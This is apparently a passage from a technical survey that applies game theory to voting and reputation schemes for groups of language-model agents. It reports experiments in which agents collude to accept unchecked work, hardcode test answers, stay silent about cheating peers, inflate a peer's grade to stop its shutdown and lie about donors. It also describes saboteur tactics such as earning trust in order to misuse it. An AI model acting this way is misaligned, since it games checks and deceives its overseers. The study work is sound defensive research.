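Harsanyi's lottery also takes place only once, before play begins. An AI agent can change type later if a malicious peer persuades it or plants instructions in something it reads. Suppose a fifth of the group is malicious at the start, and each benign agent has a 5% chance of turning malicious in the first round. The expected share of malicious agents then rises from 0.20 to 0.24, just above the cutoff of 0.238. If the remaining benign agents know about the conversions, they all vote in the first round but all abstain in the second. If only some of them know, the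 group no longer has a common µ.

Conversion also makes old evidence less valuable. In the running example, an agent whose monitor stayed silent puts the probability that its peer is malicious at 0.013, but a round later that probability is back to about 0.06, even though the peer has done nothing. Agents can't easily learn fast enough to keep up. Dekel and colleagues note that players who treat a changing process as fixed will at best learn its long-run average, and a spreading compromise may not have a stable average to learn.

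### Doing without a prior

Game theorists have also looked for solutions that don't depend on what the agents believe about each other's types. In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy would still be a best reply to the others' strategies if the agent learned everybody's type, so its prior is irrelevant.

Behfarnia and Eslami's voting game has such an equilibrium in one case, when malicious targets always attack and the reward is high enough. A watcher then gains Gb − c_v by voting, whether the target is malicious or benign, so the gain does not depend on µ. With the values used above, that gain is 0.5 for every voter in the table. This result relies on the simplification that monitors never mislead voters. It also requires malicious targets to prefer constant attack, which they don't at Behfarnia and Eslami's default values.

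If malicious targets sometimes do nothing malicious, there is no ex post equilibrium. A watcher that has seen nothing malicious should vote if the target is benign and abstain if it is malicious, so it has to estimate which is more likely.

Stephen Morris, the critic of common priors, later worked with Dirk Bergemann on robust mechanism design, which looks for rules that work whatever the participants believe about one another. They showed that, for a broad class of problems, this requirement is equivalent to requiring an ex post equilibrium. A designer may have to settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a rule that works for a known range of priors. If priors in the voting game lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and the attack rate is 30%, a reward of 3.45 instead of 3 makes every watcher vote. The drawback is that the higher reward also brings more votes from watchers that a malicious target has deliberately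 spared.

Pre-Bayesian games leave out probabilities over types altogether. Where no ex post equilibrium exists, an agent can choose the action that minimises its greatest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best action in hindsight. With a reward of 3, a voter's regret is 0.5 for failing to cast a correct vote and 2.5 for casting a wrong one. A voter that knows its monitor can err therefore abstains, whatever the monitor shows. Raising the reward doesn't change this, because the regret from a wrong vote is always 2c_v greater than the regret from a missed one. If the voter can randomise, it minimises its greatest expected regret by voting one time in six. Ignoring priors therefore ends the disagreement among the three voters but also eliminates most of their votes.

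*Misbehavior Detection in Connected Vehicle* (Attiaoui, Elmachkour and colleagues, 2025) applies the name to cars that must decide whether to accept a message about the road. Each car first decides based on its own belief that the message is true. The cars then take a majority vote, and each adjusts its belief based on the result. In the simulation, 23 cars interact 300 times. One honest car's beliefs about the others settle on the right values even when 40% of them are malicious, though more slowly than when 10% are.

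In this design, each car has its own prior rather than a common one. The program gives each car random initial beliefs about the others, and the car's payoffs depend on its beliefs. Attiaoui and colleagues do not solve for an ex post equilibrium or any other kind. Their utility formula multiplies the payoff for accepting a message by the belief that the message is true, and the payoff for rejecting it by one minus that belief. This treats the belief as the probability of accepting the message. A car that maximised its expected payoff would instead accept every message for which this belief was above a cutoff, which is about 0.58 with their example payoffs for honest cars.

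The beliefs converge because the cars get feedback after every round, but that feedback is the majority's verdict, which the model treats as the truth. This works as long as most voters are honest and the cars stay together for many rounds. If 12 of the 23 cars were malicious, the same updating would probably lead the honest ones to trust false messages.

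## When the agents' payoffs are unknown

The games so far assume that everyone knows what benign and malicious agents want. Harsanyi's method doesn't need this assumption, because an agent's type includes its payoffs. An analyst who is unsure about the payoffs can add a type for each possibility and have nature draw one at random. But the analyst must be able to list the possibilities and give each one a probability.

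### A type that nobody listed

Suppose that some agents, called protectors, watch their peers carefully but never vote to remove one. Nine voters, each with a detection rate of 0.95, judge a malicious target that attacks everyone, and conviction takes six votes. A designer who assumes that each voter is honest with probability 0.8 and malicious otherwise would expect the group to convict the target 85% of the time. If each voter is actually honest with probability 0.5, a protector with probability 0.3, and malicious otherwise, the group convicts the target 21% of the time.

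The group would also misjudge its own members. Suppose an investigation proves a target guilty after one agent voted to clear it. With only two types on the list, that agent is malicious with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.83, and a group that convicts above 0.75 would expel the agent. With protectors on the list, the probability falls to 0.38, and the agent is more likely to be a protector (0.57). The group can't discover its mistake from more evidence, because a type missing from its list has a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule leaves at zero.

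An unlikely type can still change how agents behave. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a model of collusion between reviewers who don't know each other, relies on a standard result about repeated games. If two self-interested players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to return a favour in that round. They then have no reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the first. If each thinks the other might be a type that always returns favours, the arrangement can survive for most of the game. An analyst who left that type out would predict no collusion.

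According to the survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), most models of people who judge their peers also assume that participants care only about their own chance of winning a prize, although studies of real participants find that nepotism is common. The opposite mistake is to add a new agent type for every surprising vote, because a model that can fit any result can't predict which one will occur.

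Engineers write a car's payoffs into its software, but a language model acquires its dispositions in training. Nobody has a complete list of these dispositions, so the analyst has to infer them from behaviour.

### Paying for correct verdicts

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a game that Shi and colleagues introduced earlier the same year. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, such as checking code for bugs. They exchange messages, then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the peer's complete work log. But a log is usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, and the messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and under the rule both agents must reject.

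The feedback suggests the opposite. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging the quality of a peer's work, and another 10 if the peer correctly judges the agent's work. After each episode, the agent learns whether its verdict was correct and writes a private note that stays in its memory. Its instructions are to maximise its total reward while complying with the rule.

Let p be the chance that the peer's work is correct. Without the log, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half. The agents Luo and colleagues tested solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earned 1.3.

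A penalty for accepting faulty work seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. The average rewards are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting is still better if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), so the penalty has to exceed

λ* = (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

| Chance that the peer is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
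| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 6 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

As p approaches 1, the penalty grows without bound, because the agent incurs it only when the work is faulty, which becomes rarer. A designer would also have to know p, which changes with the task and the model.

In the voting games, nobody could tell which verdicts deserved a reward. Here the scorer knows the truth and rewards correct verdicts, but this still discourages checking because most work is correct, so an agent that approves work without checking it usually earns the reward. The same problem arises in votes on whether a peer is malicious, since most peers are benign.

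### Ten models with nearly the same incentive

Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, this happened at least once in 93.6% of all runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, the rates by model were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Collusive episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% |
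| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% |

Every model in the table would earn more points by blindly accepting than by rejecting, and the gain is similar across models. Gemma's agents would have earned 8.6 points per verdict by accepting and 1.4 by rejecting, but both accepted in only 14% of episodes, so points alone can't explain why some models colluded more than others. More capable models colluded somewhat more often, as the formula would suggest, but the correlation is only about 0.46 across ten models, which is weak evidence.

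The agents also didn't start by calculating the best reply, since collusion never appeared in the first episode. They rejected, learned that their verdict had been wrong, and wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule. In Shi and colleagues' records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. After a loosening note, an agent that had been rejecting accepted next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

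An agent that cared only about points, and expected its peer to be competent, would have accepted from the start, while one that valued the rule above any number of points would never have accepted. Behavior between these extremes could reflect the agent's preferences, if it values the rule at a certain number of points. It could also reflect the agent's beliefs, since an agent that is repeatedly told its rejections are wrong may conclude that the operator doesn't really mean the rule. An analyst who sees only the verdicts can't tell which explanation is right, because both fit.

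### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on the evidence behind each verdict:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting for any p, so the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without the log, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy when logs can get through. A simple text comparison checks whether the log has arrived. The agents still see the same misleading points and feedback, and the new reward affects only their training.

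The method also assigns credit to each step separately. A private note receives the same reward as the agent's next verdict, and a message receives the average reward of both verdicts. Steps in which the agent does its own task receive a reward for getting it right. Without this task reward, the share of tasks solved was 80.8% after four rounds of training, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model.

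After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, the collusion rate over ten episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). Single agents accepted without the log in 5.5% of verdicts, down from 72.5%. The effect held under a reworded rule and different message limits. It also held with an untrained peer that kept accepting, where the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

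Trained agents were told more than three times as often as untrained agents that they were wrong, because they rejected more. They also wrote fewer notes that loosened the rule, and after such a note they accepted in 9% of cases, compared with 72% for untrained agents.

However, the reward checks that the log arrived but not that the agent read it. An agent that obtains the log and accepts without reading it earns 2p − 1, or 0.74 at p = 0.87, while one that reads it perfectly earns 1. The gain from reading is therefore at most 0.26, and it shrinks as peers improve.

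Luo and colleagues report that trained agents rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0%. But this figure combines runs in which logs could get through with runs in which they could not, where rejecting everything is correct. Separating the two using the published totals shows a much smaller improvement where logs could get through. The trained agents had learned to ask for evidence but were only slightly better at using it, accepting 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work in these runs, compared with 18 of 26 before training.

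Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained and tested in one environment, with pairs of agents, and that their method requires both a rule whose evidence a program can check and a record that agents can't alter. They cite a July 2026 security incident in which agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

A vote on whether a peer is malicious would need two more changes. First, agents would have to abstain by default when a peer's log fails to arrive. Rejecting is a safe default for a piece of work, but convicting every peer whose log is missing would let a saboteur remove honest peers by blocking their messages. Second, the training rewards correct verdicts when the log is present, so it would need cases with known answers. The designer could plant saboteurs to provide these, but the agents would then learn to recognise only the kinds of sabotage the designer thought of.

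### Collusion after the reward stops

If points drive collusion, removing the points should end it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this in Shi and colleagues' game with three models. He let 15 pairs of each model play until they had colluded twice, saved their histories, and continued each history under different conditions.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
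|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same cost, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the 10-point penalty, accepting without the log could earn at most zero for that verdict, and rejecting would earn at least zero, whatever the quality of the work. Most pairs kept accepting. Agents may not have worked out an unexplained penalty in four episodes, but that doesn't explain their behavior in the runs where they knew the reward had stopped. Telling GPT-6-Luna what it had done wrong had a larger effect than taking away points.

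Pairs that had never earned a reward never colluded. The reward therefore started the collusion, and the agents' memory sustained it. Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy after the reward had stopped. The remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts in the three models, while the fresh copy never did. The two agents ran the same model under the same rule but behaved like different types because they had different memories.

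Removing the original cause was the most reliable remedy. When Cahyono told agents that complete logs could now get through, and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. These agents could still check work and did not seem to value collusion for its own sake. The sample is biased towards persistent collusion, though, because it contains only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes.

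### Who reports a cheating peer

The agents in that game approved each other's work. A vote to remove an agent also depends on others being willing to speak against a peer. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested 420 teams across seven models. Each team had three agents built on the same model and a fourth teammate that followed a script. Each agent had to write a short piece of code that would pass five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so honest code could not pass all five.

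In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate said in the team chat that it had hardcoded the expected answer and that everyone did this. At the end, each agent wrote a report to its user. The agents had no instructions to comment on teammates, and there was no reward or penalty for doing so. The scripted teammate had no way to retaliate.

Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the teammate's cheating in 90.0% of reports, and in 96.7% when the team had heard that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 86.7% in both conditions. The other five models did so in 0% to 20% of reports. Across all models, the rate was 31.0% with an auditor and 29.0% without, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate drop to a large increase. The auditor read the chat, not the reports, so this was a weak test of whether monitoring encourages witnesses to report cheating.

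Fear of the teammate probably doesn't explain the silence. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, so its silence resembles that of a defender that doesn't watch. Most agents from the other four models read about the cheating in the message but didn't mention it.

Those four models also cheated often, while the two Claude models never did. An agent that has just hardcoded an answer may not count the same act by a teammate as misconduct, or may avoid drawing attention to it. The experiment can't show whether willingness to report is a separate disposition or part of a general preference for honest work.

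Models differ greatly in how much a group can infer from their silence. Suppose the prior probability that a peer has cheated is 0.2, and a witness always sees cheating and never reports it falsely. If the witness belongs to a model that reports 90% of the cheating it sees, its silence lowers the probability to 0.02. If the model reports only 10%, silence lowers it to 0.18. With an imperfect monitor, the group's actual detection rate is α multiplied by the reporting rate. If α is 0.95, the detection rate is 0.86 with the first witness and 0.095 with the second.

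In Behfarnia and Eslami's game as written, only the reward can make a node vote. The Claude models spoke up without a reward, which suggests that they put some value on informing the user. Assigning that value to every benign agent would be wrong for most of the models in the experiment.

Ozer and colleagues also found that a teammate's message could change how often agents cheated. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78.3% cheated when the teammate was silent, 98.3% when it confessed to cheating, and 45.0% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Some agents that copied the cheating described it as the team's norm. The message had little effect on models that had usually written the expected answer into their code before it arrived.

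### Grades that protect a peer

Leaving out a peer's cheating is passive, but in the tests described in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, some models actively falsified a peer's evaluation by inflating its score to save it from shutdown. The replication *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes another of these tests, in which a model summarises a year of another agent's financial results and gives a grade from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the guidelines require a C, which triggers a shutdown.

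The researchers measure inflation as a difference from a baseline, which should remove ordinary marking errors. The original paper's often-quoted figure of up to 99% covers all the protective behaviours it tested, including interference with the shutdown system. It isn't the rate at which models inflated grades, so a designer should not use it to estimate the share of false votes.

Models protected even peers whose records described them as uncooperative, and protected peers with good records more. In the replication, the records summarised past collaboration as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Five models again skewed their evaluations in the peer's favour, and did so more for peers with higher scores. The size of the effect was harder to reproduce than its direction. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini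 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

These graders resemble the protectors in the first example, except that their reluctance depends on the target's past conduct. A saboteur can therefore gain protection by cooperating at first. Early good behaviour already helped the saboteur in the watching game by lowering the defender's suspicion, but with these graders it helps even after the evidence is available.

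The replication gives a reason to doubt that this is loyalty among AI systems. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and across four models, protection was about as strong for the human. The models may therefore object to the penalty, whoever suffers it. If so, a group could ask its members only for findings of fact, without mentioning the consequences. The experiments didn't test this, and an agent that knows how the group works could guess the consequences anyway.

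### Factions in a vote to remove

When agents vote rather than grade a single peer, they can also take sides. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studies a game called Exclusion, in which groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of openly available models voted on whom to remove. In each round, every remaining agent named a peer and sent a message to two others. A peer left the group if about two thirds named it. The whole group won if it shrank to a set size within the time limit, and otherwise everyone lost. No agent was malicious, and no agent gained by surviving or by keeping a member of its own family in the group.

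The researchers varied only what the agents knew about each other. Some groups saw everyone's true model family, others saw shuffled family names, and others saw no labels. After each message, they recorded whether the recipient's next vote matched the sender's. They then grouped agents that tended to agree into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

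| What agents saw | Match between clusters and labels in Exclusion |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True model families | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.55 to 0.69 |

For groups without labels, the comparison uses the true families. When the labels were shuffled, a Qwen agent labelled Gemma tended to vote with others labelled Gemma. Agents also formed factions when the labels were arbitrary colours. They were therefore following the labels rather than any similarity between the underlying models.

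The factions made groups win less often. With true labels, groups of nine won 11% less often than groups without labels, and groups of twelve won 39% less often. They also generated about 40% more text.

Blocs reduce the independent evidence in a vote. If nine voters are each right 80% of the time but split into three blocs of three, and each bloc votes on one shared observation, the majority is right 90% of the time instead of 98%. Real blocs were looser, but a saboteur could exploit even a loose bloc by displaying its label, since the agents responded to false labels almost as strongly as to true ones.

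Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model identities from the agents but leaving them visible to the system that coordinates the group. An operator could still measure which models share errors. In principle, agents might recognise related models by their writing style, but the scores without labels show no sign that this produced factions here.

Exclusion votes have no correct answer, so they are limited evidence of how agents would vote on guilt. An agent with no evidence and no stake still has to choose somebody, and a label is a convenient way to choose. Good evidence against one member might outweigh the label. The clusters also measure which agents vote together, so they don't directly show that agents targeted other families.

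### Preferences or prompts

The experiments conflict with different parts of the voting game's payoffs:

| Behaviour | Assumption it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Accepting work without the log | A benign agent puts a proper check ahead of its own reward |
| Going on after the reward stops | The reward b determines how agents vote |
| Reporting rates from 0% to 97% | All benign agents have the same cost of voting c_v and the same concern for the group |
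| Inflating a peer's grade | The losses c_gm and c_gb depend only on whether the verdict is wrong |
| Voting with agents that share a label | Payoffs don't depend on the identity of the other agents |

An analyst could add a term to the payoffs for each row, such as a value for protecting a good colleague or for agreeing with one's own family. This makes sense only if the terms are stable, so that a preference that predicts votes in one setting persists when the designer rewords the instructions or changes an irrelevant detail.

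Much of the evidence suggests that these behaviours depend on the prompt. Factions appeared only with labels. Collusion disappeared when Cahyono wiped the agents' memory, which is part of the text the model reads. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about their own shutdown. Adding a peer to the scenario raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

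The replication of the peer-preservation tests found that more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often. It measured protection by whether the model copied a peer's files to safety, not by grades. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different results from those they had published, possibly because the company had changed the model's service.

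Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer, and that the models learned about the relationship from documents they found during the task. This answers the objection that the models were instructed to protect a peer. It doesn't show a stable preference, because the documents were also part of the models' input, and the researchers wrote them.

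Some dispositions do seem to belong to the model. The two Claude models reported cheating at nearly the same rate with and without an auditor. Luo and colleagues' training changed how agents responded to identical prompts, and the change persisted when the rule was reworded. But both results come from a single kind of task, and a rate that holds across two versions of one prompt might not hold in a vote on removal.

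The distinction matters to a designer because the remedies differ. Agents with stable preferences should respond to rewards and penalties, and the designer can try to work out how large these must be. In Cahyono's experiment, points had little effect once the agents were colluding, but clearing the memory or repairing the channel ended the collusion. For such agents, editing what they read is likely to work better than raising the reward for a correct vote.

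Harsanyi's framework could still describe these agents, with a type for each combination of model, instructions and memory. But in that framework nature draws types before play begins, whereas these types would change with every message. A saboteur could then influence a vote without voting, by supplying text that honest agents use to infer how the group behaves. The scripted teammate supplied such text when it told DeepSeek's agents that everyone cheats.

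## Voting and reputation schemes tested on language-model agents

Engineers have built several voting and reputation schemes for groups of language-model agents and tested them against planted saboteurs. In most tests, the agents answer a question, such as a maths problem, instead of judging one of their members. The scheme succeeds if the group's final answer is right, a property called robustness. Detection means identifying the malicious member, and a scheme can achieve either robustness or detection without the other.

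### Credibility scores from an outside judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score that starts at 0.5. The agents answer a question, exchange messages and may revise their answers. A coordinator, itself a language model, reads the answers together with the scores and writes the final answer. A stronger model, the judge, then gives that answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and divides the credit or blame among the agents. An agent's share is its contribution score, CSc, and its credibility becomes

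new score = old score × (1 + η × CSc × r)

where η is a learning rate. The agents never see these numbers, which makes them harder to game.

As printed, the formula would lower the score of every agent that contributed to a wrong answer, but in the paper's two worked examples some scores rise after a wrong answer. The figures fit a rule that first subtracts the average share (0.2 for five agents) from each agent's share, with η at about 0.1. Scores change slowly under this rule. An agent that the judge blames for 40% of each wrong answer loses about 2% of its score each time, so it takes about 34 wrong answers to halve the score.

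In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. All five ran the same small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. On a set of grade-school maths problems, adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 agents, and from 23% to 43% for Llama agents that passed messages along a chain ordered by credibility.

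On the same problems, an ordinary majority vote did even better, although most voters were saboteurs. Some saboteurs switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that they switched either to avoid detection or because the honest agents had persuaded them, but a determined attacker would not be persuaded.

The scheme can cope with a malicious majority because the judge, not the vote, decides which answers count as correct. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 agents' accuracy fell by 54%. On a code-writing test, even GPT-4o mini often approved faulty programs. The group with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% of the test's problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might be more effective.

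### A median of many judges

Jo and Park (*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, 2025) replace the single judge with a panel. Worker agents answer independently, and evaluator agents give each answer five marks from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. Each evaluator's marks for an answer form a point in five dimensions. The group takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points, and chooses the answer with the highest median. A few extreme marks shift this median much less than they would shift an average.

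Up to nine workers ran open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and the evaluators ran stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The chosen answer was right on 71 of 100 exam questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two rules under which the group votes on one leader's proposal. But Jo and Park simulated those two rules by assuming that a leader whose answer had a particular middle rank would win, so the gap depends partly on that assumption.

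The resilience test used one question with ten answers, one of them from a malicious worker. Eight honest evaluators scored the answers alongside a growing number of malicious ones, which gave the malicious answer full marks and the others zero. A correct answer won when there were six malicious evaluators (43% of the panel). With seven (47%), the malicious answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority.

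This probably happened because the seven attackers gave identical marks while the honest evaluators' marks were scattered, and a geometric median can settle on a tight cluster slightly short of a majority. An ordinary median of each answer's total marks would have withstood the attack. Based on the published scores, two correct answers would have tied for first place with 66 points, and the malicious answer would have had 39.

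### Agents that filter their neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use no judges. They assume that an agent cannot tell a peer's honest mistake from a lie, so they treat faulty and adversarial agents alike. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers among those it rated below its own, where F is the largest number of bad neighbours any agent is assumed to have. It then revises its answer using the rest, and repeats the process for six rounds.

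Most tests used seven agents: four strong honest ones, two weak honest ones and one adversary, with F set to 3. The baseline was an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. When the strong agents ran GPT-4o mini and the weak ones ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, the final majority was right on 79% to 80% of 100 maths problems, compared with 35% to 43% for the baseline. However, the adversary always claimed full confidence, a lie that defeats the baseline. A strong agent working alone scored 77% to 81%, so the network added almost nothing.

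In a test with a more recent model, four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents faced three adversaries on competition maths problems. The final majority was right 93.3% of the time, against 10% for the baseline. But each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Even with filtering, talking to the adversaries did some harm. (Three adversaries among seven also exceed the classical Byzantine limit of two. The method can attempt this because agents can check a maths answer for themselves.)

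### Gossip about peers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents judge each other. In each round of the main game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor. Instead, it posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors use these messages and their own memories, rather than a calculated score, to decide whether the next recipient deserves help.

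Eight models were tested in games of 36 rounds, each played by nine agents running the same model. When agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, gossip raised the donation rate from 0% to 98% for o4-mini and from 8% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When they knew which round was the last, o4-mini agents donated only 2% of the time even with gossip, since a good reputation has no benefit after the final round. A group that disbands after one vote would have the same problem.

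Zhu and colleagues then included two colluders in a group of nine (22% of the members). The colluders never donated, and they praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The regular agents compared the public messages with their own experience and gradually stopped helping agents that had refused to donate.

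Colluders were easier to catch in this game because a recipient knows for certain whether it received a donation, so there are no false alarms, and because the colluders exposed themselves whenever it was their turn to donate. A colluder that donated to almost everyone and lied about a single target would be much harder to catch. The comparison of earnings does not show how often an innocent agent lost a donation because of false criticism.

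Regular agents sometimes lied too. One Qwen3 agent received a donation and then publicly accused the donor of refusing. When Zhu and colleagues let donors report on their own conduct, Qwen3 agents never donated and admitted it only 36% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model always donated and always reported truthfully.

### The game behind the scores

The four schemes make different assumptions about the attackers, and these matter as much as the formulas:

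| Scheme | Who supplies the truth | What attackers did in the tests | Limit on attackers | Effect of a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores | An outside judge | Inserted errors from the start | None if the judge is reliable; tested with up to 4 of 5 | More weight |
| Geometric median | The honest evaluators | Gave fixed marks | A minority of evaluators | None |
| Neighbour filtering | Each agent's own checking | Repeated wrong answers | At most F neighbours per agent | None |
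| Gossip | Each agent's own experience | Never donated and lied about others | None stated; tested with two colluders | More help from others |

None of these attackers seriously adapted to the defence, and none behaved well first to gain influence. The two schemes that keep no record of past conduct give an agent no reason to do so. When a good record earns an agent more weight, an attacker can benefit later from behaving well at first, as did the attacker who waited for monitoring to stop.

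### Earning trust in order to misuse it

Suppose five agents vote on a series of targets, and each vote is weighted by the voter's record. Beta reputation, an established method, estimates a voter's accuracy as (right + 1)/(right + wrong + 2). The weight is the natural logarithm of the estimated odds that the voter is right, which is best when voters are honest and err independently. Four honest agents have each been right in eight of ten rounds. The fifth is a saboteur that knows who its allies are and has voted correctly in all ten.

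| Voter | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest agent | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Saboteur | 0.92 | 2.40 |

In the eleventh round, the agents vote on whether to convict the saboteur's ally. Three honest agents vote to convict. The fourth, whose monitor missed the attack, votes with the saboteur to acquit. The unweighted vote is three to two for conviction, but the weighted vote is 3.50 to 3.30 for acquittal.

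With equal votes, the saboteur would need at least two of the four honest agents to be wrong, which happens 18% of the time. With its accumulated weight, it needs at least one to be wrong, which happens 59% of the time.

If an investigation proves the target guilty, the saboteur's weight falls to 1.70, and the saboteur needs about 14 more correct votes before it can overturn another verdict this way. If the group instead scores members by whether they agreed with the verdict, the saboteur gains credit and the three agents that voted correctly lose it.

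Ebrahimi and colleagues' scores would also change slowly. Under the rule that fits their examples, 30 right answers with a 40% share of the credit raise an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.91, and it takes about as many wrong answers to bring it back to 0.5.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme designed to counter such attackers. The scheme adjusts each agent's historical weight using evidence from the current task: how well the agent's answer agrees with the others, how a small verifier model assesses it, and whether a separate detector finds signs of manipulation. It also caps the total influence of agents that run the same model. In one of the attacks tested, the malicious agents built a reputation and then misbehaved on every later task. In another, they all built a reputation but only a selected few misbehaved.

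Averaged over all attack types, the scheme was right on 61.95% of maths problems, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven baselines, which included Beta reputation. It beat every baseline in 84 of 112 attack conditions, including all 28 in which ten agents ran a mix of models.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme works without the correct answers, but it uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to update the agents' records, so a verifier error makes both less reliable. The verifier would also have less to work with if agents voted on a peer's conduct. It can check the centre of a circle using the equation in the question, but it has no similar calculation for checking an accusation that a peer deleted a file.

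Other designs leave more room for this attack. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner sets trust weights from questions with known answers and writes each agent's weight next to its messages. In one version, ten warm-up questions fix the weights for the rest of the run, so an agent that answers those ten well could mislead its neighbours from then on. Another version keeps checking a random 20% of questions, so an agent that lied every time would get an average of four lies through before the first check.

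*To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls the tactic "trust camouflage" and argues that checking each message and recording each agent's violations will expose the agent once it deviates. This method helps against a saboteur that keeps attacking, but it works too late if the first deviation is the vote that matters.

### Outvoting a saboteur or finding it

The geometric median and neighbour filtering protect the answer but don't identify saboteurs, so a saboteur that fails to change the answer to one question has the same influence on the next. Credibility scores and gossip leave a record of each member, which a group could use as evidence in a vote on removal.

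But a low credibility score means that an agent gave poor answers, not that it is malicious. Suppose an honest agent with a weak model is right 60% of the time, while a saboteur with a strong model lies on 20% of the questions and is right on the other 80%. A group that removes the member with the lowest score would expel the honest agent.

Lee and colleagues' published averages imply that the adversary in the first maths test was never right, while the weak honest agents' first answers were right on 22% to 26% of problems. A record of about 20 questions would usually be enough to tell the adversary from the weak agents, but a saboteur can avoid detection by answering most questions correctly.

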